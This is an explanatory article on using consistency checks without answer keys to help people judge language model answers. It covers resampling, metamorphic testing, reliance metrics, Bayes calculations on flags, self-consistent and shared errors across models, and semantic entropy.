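# Using consistency checks without known answers to help people judge when to trust a language model

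## What checks without an answer key are, and what well-placed trust means

A language model is a program that produces text, and a chatbot that runs on one will answer almost any question in the same fluent, assured prose, whether or not the answer is right. The person asking usually has no ground truth, or known correct answer, to compare the reply with. A consistency check tests the reply without one by comparing several of the system's outputs. Software asks the question again, rewords it or alters the answer, and then checks whether the replies fit together. Researchers hope that seeing the results will help people better decide which answers to accept.

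Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give before entering a flat in her city, and the reply is that the law requires 48 hours. She does not know the statute, and nothing in the wording helps her judge the answer. The system runs the question five more times and gets 48 hours in four replies and 24 in one. It rewords the question from the landlord's side and gets 48 again. Then it runs a follow-up question about whether a landlord who gave 30 hours' notice broke the law. The answer is no, which cannot be true if the minimum is 48 hours. The tenant now sees a short report beside the original answer, stating that five of six answers to her question agreed and that one follow-up contradicted the 48-hour answer.

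A test suite is the set of checks that a system generates and runs for one answer. If the answer fails one or more checks, the system may flag it, and a flag on a correct answer is a false alarm. Contextualisation means showing an answer with the results of its checks. The tenant still has to decide whether to trust the answer. It may be that 48 hours is right and the model only got the yes-or-no question wrong. Even if every reply had agreed, 48 hours could still have been wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake however the question is phrased. This is called a self-consistent error, and checks of this kind do not flag it.

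She could look the law up, but many people don't check a model's answers. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on model outputs without verifying them, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users verified regularly. In their own survey, from the winter of 2024–25, 68% of the 187 respondents who used language models had come across hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs. About half of the respondents said their trust had not changed.

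### How often models still guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) named AA-Omniscience. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) chose factual questions that are hard for leading models, which must answer from memory, without search tools. The benchmark's current page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines what the firm calls the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate would be 0% for a model that said so every time it did not know the answer, and 100% for one that always guessed instead and was wrong.

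The rate varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports mid-November rates of 59% for OpenAI's flagship GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports late-October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

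The hallucination rate counts only the questions a model fails to get right, so working out how often a user would see a wrong answer takes some arithmetic. Claude Opus 5.5 had a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 48. Together, these imply that it got about 65% of questions right and 17% wrong, with the rest partial or declined. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right, 58%, but it gave wrong answers to only 11% of the other 42%, which is fewer than five in every hundred questions overall.

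Models have improved, but unevenly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the benchmark first appeared, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a drop on an earlier version of the test, from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, GPT-6 Astra scored 50% and its successor scored 59%, so the newer model guesses more. These figures don't measure the error rate on everyday questions, which are mostly easier and which a chatbot can often answer with a web search. They do show that users cannot count on a leading model to decline to answer when it lacks the answer.

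### Testing software when nobody knows the right output

Software engineers faced the tenant's difficulty long before chatbots existed. They test a program by giving it an input and comparing its output with the correct one. The test oracle is whatever determines whether the output is correct, such as a person, a formula or another program. The oracle problem is that many programs have no practical oracle. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path through a network. In a large network, nobody can tell by looking whether there is a shorter path than the one the program found.

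Chen and colleagues got round the problem by running the program again on a related input, chosen so that the two outputs must have a known relation. For example, if a route planner for walkers gives the shortest walk from the station to the museum as 3.4 km, the shortest walk back must also be 3.4 km, since the same paths serve in both directions. If the planner gives 3.1 km for the return, at least one of its answers is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the true distance. Chen and colleagues also split the route. The shortest distance from the start to a point on the shortest path, plus the shortest distance from that point to the end, must equal the total. On a small example network, either test can expose a program with one faulty line in the step that updates distances.

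A rule like this, called a metamorphic relation, specifies whether and how the output should change when the tester changes the input in a known way. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, describe the procedure in four steps. The tester picks a source input, transforms it into one or more follow-up inputs, runs the system on all of them and checks whether the outputs satisfy the relation. Their example is a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change the label. If f is the program and x₁ and x₂ are the two sentences, the relation is f(x₁) = f(x₂). Different labels indicate a fault, even if the tester doesn't know which label is right.

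Such a relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, because an incorrect program can satisfy it too. For example, the route planner could give 3.4 km in both directions and still miss a footbridge that shortens the walk to 2.9 km. Chen and colleagues acknowledged the same limit in program checkers, an earlier technique for verifying outputs automatically. A checker rejects only wrong outputs, but it may also accept some wrong ones.

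With language models, even a failed check is less conclusive. Zheng and colleagues point out that identical prompts can produce different replies, sometimes even at settings meant to remove randomness. Rewording a question may also shift its meaning slightly, in which case two different answers can both be correct. So a mismatch that would prove the route planner faulty is only a warning sign about a chatbot's answer.

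Chen and colleagues meant their method for software in use as well as in development, because live software handles so much data that people do not normally verify its outputs. Much the same is true of a deployed chatbot.

### How the checks differ from fact-checking and from stated confidence

A fact-check compares an answer with something outside the system, such as a statute or an encyclopedia. It can catch a self-consistent error, one that the model repeats every time, if a correct source covers the question. Consistency checks need no source, so they are attractive when a search finds nothing useful, but they miss self-consistent errors for the same reason. The distinction is less clear when a chatbot searches the web before it answers. If every rerun retrieves the same faulty page, the replies may agree only because of that page.

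A model's stated confidence is different from agreement across reruns. When a model writes that it is 90% sure, that statement is also generated text, and the model can produce it as fluently as it produces a wrong answer. On a screen, "90% confident" and "9 of 10 reruns agreed" look like the same claim, but the rerun figure counts what the system actually did. Researchers have to find out by experiment how often answers with that much agreement are right.

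### Measures for the checks

Researchers usually test a check by running it on benchmark questions and using the answer key to mark the results. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and a check flags 25 answers, 15 of them wrong and 10 false alarms.

- Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong: 15 of 25, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of wrong answers that the check flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
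- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, about 67% in this case, and it is low whenever either of them is low.
- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to checks that give a score, and it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, so that 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.
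- Calibration is the match between scores and frequencies: of the answers that a system scores at 80%, about 80% should be right.

Papers differ on whether they treat wrong answers or right ones as the positive class. The choice changes precision, recall and F1 but not AUROC. A score can also be well calibrated without helping users tell which answers to doubt. If 80 of 100 answers are right and the system shows "80%" beside every one, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5.

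### Trust, reliance and when reliance is appropriate

To find out whether a check helps people, researchers have to look at what people do with the answers, as well as measuring the check itself. The usual first step is to separate trust, which is an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is the observable behaviour of accepting or rejecting its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that the two do not always match. A person may have little trust in a system but have to use it anyway, or may trust it highly because it tends to agree with them. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot show whether people accepted the right answers.

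Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Ryser and colleagues take a related idea, calibrated trust, from earlier work on automation: a person's trust should match what the system can do. Calibrated trust is useful but not enough, because someone who knows that a chatbot is right three times in four may still not know which quarter of its answers to reject. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents trusted the information fully when a mistake would not matter and "more like 70-80%" when it had to be correct. Adjusting trust to the stakes in this way is reasonable, but it doesn't help the person identify which answers are false.

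Experimenters commonly measure reliance by having participants answer alone, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure like this. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes for cases in which only the person or only the AI is right at first.

| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Person switches | Person keeps first answer |
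|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both. Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR), from the top row, is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative positive self-reliance (RSR), from the bottom row, is the share in which the person kept their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. If someone starts out wrong 40 times when the AI is right and switches 28 times, their RAIR is 70%. If they start out right 10 times when the AI is wrong and keep their answer 4 times, their RSR is 40%. Researchers need both numbers, since a person who always switches gets a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero. When the AI is accurate,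 RSR is also harder to estimate than RAIR because it tends to rest on few cases.

The ratios can't measure reliance when a person's first answer already matches the advice, because the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. Many chatbot users, like the tenant, also have no first answer to switch from. Studies of such situations can instead compare how often people accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones. The gap between those rates reflects discrimination, a person's ability to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones, as distinct from how readily the person accepts answers overall.

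### When accuracy rises and error-spotting does not

Many experiments report how often participants end up with the correct answer. This seems the natural measure of success, and it can mislead badly. Take a question with two possible answers and an AI that is right 75% of the time. Anyone who rejects the AI's answer is choosing the other one, so people end up correct either by accepting right advice or by rejecting wrong advice:

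accuracy = 0.75 × (acceptance of right advice) + 0.25 × (1 − acceptance of wrong advice)

If people accept 70% of the advice, right and wrong alike, their accuracy is 52.5% + 7.5% = 60%. If a change to the screen raises acceptance to 80%, again for right and wrong alike, their accuracy becomes 60% + 5% = 65%. They have gained five points without getting better at spotting errors. In every 100 questions, they now accept 20 wrong answers instead of 17.5.

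| | Accept right advice | Accept wrong advice | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 60% |
| More acceptance across the board | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 65% |
| Better discrimination | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 65% |

In the last row, accuracy reaches the same 65% because people accept as much right advice as before and reject more of the wrong advice, which is what consistency checks are supposed to help them do. In the middle row, the whole gain comes from people accepting more advice, right or wrong, from an AI that is usually right. Each further 10-point rise in this blanket acceptance would add 5 points of accuracy, up to 75% when people accept everything and their own judgment adds nothing. With an AI that was right only 40% of the time, a 10-point rise would lower accuracy by 2 points.

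The share of advice that people follow is also a poor guide to whether their trust is well placed. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works out the range of accuracy possible for a given share. By the same reasoning, people who follow 75% of the advice of an AI that is right 75% of the time could be anywhere from 50% to 100% accurate, depending on which quarter of the advice they reject.

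One remedy is to calculate the loss from each kind of failure separately. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) does this for following the AI too much or too little overall and for poor discrimination, which means failing to tell when to follow it. The paper reanalyzes an experiment by Lai and Tan in which some participants saw a heatmap explaining the AI's prediction and others were told how accurate the AI was. Both groups lost a similar amount from their overall level of reliance, but those who knew the AI's accuracy lost less from poor discrimination.

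The trap also appears in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on exactly 75% of the cars. Participants who saw only the overall advice were correct 61.8% of the time. Those who also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation, were correct 66.9% of the time. They accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%), but they also accepted wrong advice more often (64.6% against 56.2%). Accuracy was therefore about five points higher with the fuller display, while the gap between the two acceptance rates was only slightly larger, at 12.8 points against 11.6.

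## Why inconsistency points to error, and why consistency does not prove an answer right

A consistency check can help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones only if its result carries some information about which answers are wrong. Some of that information follows from logic. The minimum notice for entering a flat cannot be both 48 hours and 24 hours, so if a chatbot gives both figures in reply to the same question, at least one is wrong. When replies split into incompatible groups, at most one group can be right. If six replies split into groups of three, two and one, at least three of the replies are wrong.

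The split does not show which figure is wrong. Agreement proves even less, because compatible answers can all be false together.

Agreement does not prove an answer right, but in practice it is still evidence. Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model without a firm answer will often guess differently on different runs. Agreement is weaker evidence when the wrong answers vary less, and on a yes-or-no question they cannot vary at all because there is only one.

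### How much a flag is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged answer is wrong from the system's error rate, the test suite's recall and its false-alarm rate (the share of right answers that it flags). Suppose the suite flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The table applies the rule to 1,000 answers from a system that is wrong 10% of the time and 1,000 from a system that is wrong 2% of the time.

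| Out of 1,000 answers | 10% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and flagged | 60 | 12 |
| Wrong and not flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Right but flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Right and not flagged | 810 | 882 |
| Chance that a flagged answer is wrong | 40% | 11% |
| Chance that an unflagged answer is wrong | 4.7% | 0.9% |

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds that a flagged answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × (recall ÷ false-alarm rate)

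Here the ratio in brackets is 6, so a flag multiplies the odds of error by six for any system. Odds of 1 to 9 become 6 to 9, a 40% chance of error, and odds of 2 to 98 become 12 to 98, an 11% chance. A second failed check would multiply the odds by six again, raising 40% to 80%, but only if the two checks go wrong for unrelated reasons, which is rarely true of checks that run on the same model.

So as models improve, a flag is less likely to mark a real error. A user who looks up every flagged answer finds one error per two or three lookups with the weaker system, and one per nine or so with the better one. For 40% of flags to remain correct at a 2% error rate, the suite would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1.8%. Flags are also more reliable on harder questions, where models make more errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong on about 17% of the hard factual questions in AA-Omniscience,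 and at that rate 55% of the suite's flags would be correct. On easy everyday questions to the same model, most flags would be false alarms.

Figures from a real study are similar to the invented ones. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, most of them from professional exams, along with altered versions of each question. They scored how well the answers matched on a scale from 0 to 1. Their counts imply that flagging scores below 0.8 would catch 40% of the wrong answers (the recall) and flag 7.5% of the right ones (the false-alarm rate). The error rate was 8.7% overall, 34% for flagged answers and 5.8% for unflagged answers, so keeping only the unflagged answers would cut the error rate by about a third.

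### What repetition can catch

The simplest check is to ask the model the same question again. If the model gives a particular wrong answer with probability q on each run, and the runs are independent, then k further runs will all repeat that answer with probability q^k. With q = 0.5, five further runs all repeat the error only 3% of the time, so the check nearly always exposes it. With q = 0.95, they all repeat it 77% of the time. Using twenty further runs lowers that to 36%, but with q = 0.99, even twenty would leave 82% of such errors undetected.

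The formula applies to right answers too. If a model gives the right answer 95% of the time, five further samples will include at least one different answer 23% of the time. If every mismatch is flagged, extra samples catch more errors but also cause more false alarms. Even unlimited sampling would show only how often the model gives each answer. If the model gives its most common answer 95% of the time on each of two questions, and that answer is right for one and wrong for the other, repeated sampling cannot show which is right.

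How much repetition helps therefore depends on how many real errors have a high q. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) measured the share of wrong answers for which the model had still put at least 20% probability on the right concept at the decisive point in its reply. This share rose from 16% in a model with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 47% in one with 70 billion. If 20% were also the chance of a right answer on each run, five reruns would produce at least one right answer 67% of the time. Reruns would be less likely to produce a right answer for the remaining errors, which were still more than half of the total in the largest model.

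### Errors that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "self-consistent errors" and counted them. For each question, they took the model's answer with randomness turned off and 15 more with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A detector based on sampling did no better than chance on the self-consistent errors.

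If progress mostly removes the errors that checks can catch, recall falls along with the error rate, which adds to the problem of rare errors. If the better system in the table also had its recall halved, to 30%, only about 6% of its flags would be right. The false-alarm rate might fall too, if better models also repeat their right answers more consistently, so the net effect needs to be measured for each new model.

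Models can give the same wrong answer even when the question is changed. Zhang and colleagues reworded questions, reordered the options, added distracting text and translated into other languages, and 60% of wrong answers still scored at least 0.8 for consistency. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer to the original question and all three variations. Raising the consistency threshold from 0.5 to perfect agreement only reduced the share of all answers that were both consistent and wrong from 7.2% to 5.05%.

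One of the study's alterations negated the question, so the right answer should have changed. An unchanged answer is therefore a failure, and a metamorphic relation that required a different answer would flag it. A better choice of relation can thus detect some errors that look undetectable in this study.

On harder questions, agreement among a model's answers can be almost useless as evidence that they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers to GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered each question 50 times per trial, and three Claude models answered 10 times in a smaller follow-up. The table compares the most common answer's overall error rate with its error rate when at least 80% of the samples agreed on it. The row from Zhang and colleagues uses their own consistency score instead.

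| Study | Model | Questions | Wrong overall | Wrong despite high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Finance | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Ding | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPQA | 37% | 20% |
| Ding | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPQA | 42% | 36% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 | GPQA | 52% | 48% |

For GPT-4.1, high agreement lowered the chance of error by only four percentage points. When Ding shuffled the options, the majority answer of a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, stayed the same in content on only 35% of questions. This suggests that an option's position often influenced the choice, so some of the agreement was unrelated to the science. The Claude rows are based on 48 questions. A minority of GPQA items seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, so the true error rates are probably somewhat lower.

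On medical questions, a model's unanimous answers can be wrong much more often when the questions are harder. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, drew eight answers per question from a model with 8 billion parameters. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight agreed 59% of the time, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On an expert-level set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

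The causes of repeated errors are less clear than their rates. One possible cause is post-training, which follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) examined false statements that models had generated on the way to correct final answers, and found that the models later chose those statements over abstaining. Another possible cause is step-by-step reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen models with reasoning on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. Reasoning raised that figure in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. It also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%. Users benefit a great deal overall, but the remaining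 errors are harder to catch by resampling.

Consistency is also a poor basis for choosing between models. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), among models with similar benchmark knowledge, those that applied medical concepts more consistently were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the model would make these mistakes.

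### Errors that different models share

One remedy is to ask a different model, which might make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this idea, and uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

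Newer studies in other fields found similar overlap. On the finance questions, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 3.5 times as many consistent errors as they would if their mistakes were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Although at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, their majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

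Multiple choice somewhat exaggerates the problem because it offers every model the same tempting wrong option, while open-ended answers leave more room to differ. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined references to nonexistent software components in generated code and found that 55% of invented module names turned up in more than one model, but only 25% of other invented names did. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made a self-consistent error.

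That 9.6% is compatible with the 60% on Helm because the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues started from all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those where the larger model was right. Tan and colleagues also required every sample from the larger model to repeat the error, and they asked questions without answer options. A figure that starts from all the first model's errors is more useful to someone deciding whether to consult a second model, though the 9.6% comes from a single pair of older models.

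Statisticians can express the overlap as a number of effective votes. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their combined opinion is worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding any number of similar models could not raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

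Asking a new model still adds more information than sampling the same model again. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of quantities, and errors correlated at 0.91 between two estimates from the same model and at 0.59 between estimates from different models. By the same formula, thirty estimates from one model were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones, and thirty from different models to about 1.7. *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers labelling products for online shops, found correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

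### How far a second model helps

These rates allow a rough estimate of how many errors one extra model can help catch. Suppose that two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, that their errors correlate at 0.5, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Then both are wrong on 5.5% of questions, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent, and they give the same wrong answer on 3.3%. Flagging every disagreement catches 67% of the first model's errors but also flags 5% of its right answers. A flagged answer is wrong about 60% of the time, and an unflagged one 3.7% of the time. If the errors were independent, the check would catch 94% of the first model's errors.

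*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured correlations close to the one assumed above: 0.68 between repeated runs of one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between families. A panel cannot detect an error by checking for agreement if all its members give the same wrong answer. Liu calculates the probability of such an error by multiplying the probability that all the models are wrong by the probability that, if they are, they all give the same wrong answer. For four models with the 10% error rate and 0.5 correlation above, the probability that all four are wrong is 3%, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent.

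In Liu's tests, the reliability of unanimous answers depended heavily on the subject. Four models from different families agreed on 85% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and were right 99.5% of the time when they agreed. On GPQA, a set of science questions, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time. Liu found that many of the shared errors on GPQA came from a convention that every model applied, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for something else.

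A second model can also inspect the first model's answer instead of producing its own. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal activity of a second model as it read the answer, which improved the detection of self-consistent errors. The gain was largest with a much bigger second model, and the second model's family mattered less. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, 2026) had less success with a procedure in which some models quote evidence about a claim and an auditor model assesses each quotation. Using an auditor from another family did not make the verdicts more accurate, or more independent of those from a single model that read the same evidence. They also cite earlier work in which stronger models' errors were much harder for a verifier to detect, so a cheap verifier may be least useful for the best models.

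### When inconsistent answers are no fault

We can conclude that one of two different answers is wrong only if both answer the same question and that question has a single right answer. Many questions don't meet this condition. If the tenant's city requires 24 hours' notice for repairs and 48 for viewings, a chatbot that gives each figure once has made no factual error, although it should have explained the difference. The flag is still useful here because it shows that the question needs more detail.

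Software cannot yet reliably tell whether answers differ because the question is ambiguous or because the model is making errors. In *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025) generated several answers to each question and trained a classifier to infer from them whether the question was ambiguous. The classifier was right at most 70.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues propose tracking minority answers in systems that retrieve evidence and answer again over several rounds. They treat a minority answer that appears in every round as a sign of real ambiguity, and one that appears only in some rounds as more likely to be random variation.

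People disagree about such questions too. In the data Kohli used, 100 people labelled each pair of sentences, and on some pairs they were far from unanimous. Kohli counted the majority label as correct, so a model that gave a reasonable minority reading was marked wrong.

Other questions have several correct answers. Two programs can do the same job with entirely different code, and a check that compares their text will report a disagreement. This may be one reason why *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) found that similarity among sampled programs was only slightly better than chance at separating failing programs from working ones. Liu instead counted two programs as agreeing if they gave identical outputs on the same inputs. Programs on which the whole panel agreed passed their tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when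 the panel split. Similarly, if a factual question asks for a moon of Jupiter, "Io" and "Europa" should not count as a contradiction.

Evenly balanced choices produce the most misleading flags. If someone asks which of two similar job offers to take, and the model recommends the first 55% of the time, six runs will all agree less than 4% of the time. A check that flags any mismatch will therefore flag this question almost every time, even though neither recommendation is an error. The disagreement correctly reflects how close the choice is. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, make a related distinction for advice that has no answer key. If a recommendation changes when the user adds a reasonable detail, such as a long commute, they treat it as conditionally supported rather than faulty.

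Finally, some variation comes only from the randomness with which models generate text. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) repeatedly fed models' output back to them and found that pairs of runs from the same starting point diverged 35% of the time through sampling alone. The paper recommends measuring this background rate and subtracting it before treating disagreement as a sign of error. The rate will differ between systems, and long free-form replies can vary more than a single figure such as 48 hours.

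## Benchmark experiments that ask the same question again

The simplest check relies on the randomness that makes a language model's replies vary. Software asks the model the same question several times, groups the replies by meaning, and calculates a score from how much the meanings vary.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how the model uses these probabilities. At 0 it picks the likeliest token nearly every time, so replies barely vary, and at 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In a common set-up, the model generates the answer a user would see at a temperature at or near 0, and the samples for comparison at a higher one.

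### From ten replies to one score

Suppose the system asks the tenant's question ten times. Seven replies give 48 hours, two give 24 hours, and one says that the law sets no fixed period. The simplest score is the share of replies that match the answer on the screen, which is 70% if that answer is 48 hours.

Semantic entropy, the best-known alternative, measures how widely the replies spread over different meanings. If p(c) is the share of replies with meaning c, then

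semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where the sum runs over all the meanings. For the tenant's question, this gives

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

| How ten replies split | Share in the largest group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 7, 3 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 5, 5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 70% | 0.80 |
| All different | 10% | 2.30 |

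The two scores can rank questions differently. The tenant's question looks more doubtful by entropy than a question whose replies split evenly between two answers, even though its most common answer has much more support. Entropy also stays the same whichever answer is shown. If the screen showed the reply that only one sample in ten gave, the entropy would still be 0.80, but the share of matching replies would fall to 10%. The share is therefore probably the better score to show beside a particular answer.

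### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) proposed a check that needs only the text of a chatbot's replies, which was useful because developers often had no access to a commercial chatbot's token probabilities. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, then labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found only 27% accurate. They then generated 20 more passages on each subject and compared every original sentence with each of them. In the version that worked best, a language model answers yes or no to whether each new passage supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0 and a no as 1, and the sentence's score is the average, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 passages fail to support scores 0.75.

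Manakul and colleagues reported the area under the precision–recall curve, roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random scores would get 73 out of 100, because 73% of the sentences contained errors. The check got 93.4, and the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities got 87.5. Many of the passages were invented from start to finish, which made the task easier. On a harder version, which excluded those passages and tested only the detection of seriously wrong sentences, the check got 53.2, token probabilities 38.9 and chance 29.7. Replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the check's score to 65.3, so it performed considerably worse without a source.

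Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tried to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that another random draw could have produced a different answer. The method was not meant to catch self-consistent errors. For each question, they drew ten answers, grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy across the groups. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. A simpler "discrete" version counts every answer equally, as in the tenant's example, and worked about as well.

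Farquhar and colleagues tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia, biomedical questions, Google queries and simple maths problems. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from token probabilities without grouping by meaning, and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true after showing it the alternatives. Asking the model worked better with larger models, and they suggested that it might become competitive in very capable ones.

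### Deciding which replies mean the same

Both formulas depend on the software correctly identifying which replies mean the same thing. It raises false alarms when it separates replies that agree and hides errors when it groups together replies that differ.

Exact matching works for numbers and multiple-choice answers, but in free text it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. This makes little difference when answers are very short. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 2,000 factual questions and sampled ten answers to each. Agreement in exact wording had an average AUROC of 0.791, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning.

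For longer answers, researchers often use an entailment model, a small language model trained to classify whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Farquhar and colleagues put two replies in the same group if each follows from the other, given the question. This rule can be too strict. In one of their examples, some replies to a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service gave "1 October 1998", while others gave only the year. The full date implies the year, but not the reverse, so the software put the replies in different groups and raised a false alarm.

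Another approach uses an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that software can calculate how similar two texts are. Someone then has to set a threshold for how similar two answers must be to count as the same. A loose threshold can merge answers that differ in the one detail that matters, such as a digit. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, used embeddings to compare figures that models had read from handwritten cheques. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.500, the value it would have if the replies for every cheque had formed a single group. A measure calculated from the same similarities without a threshold reached 0.774, so the replies evidently did differ in informative ways that were lost in the grouping.

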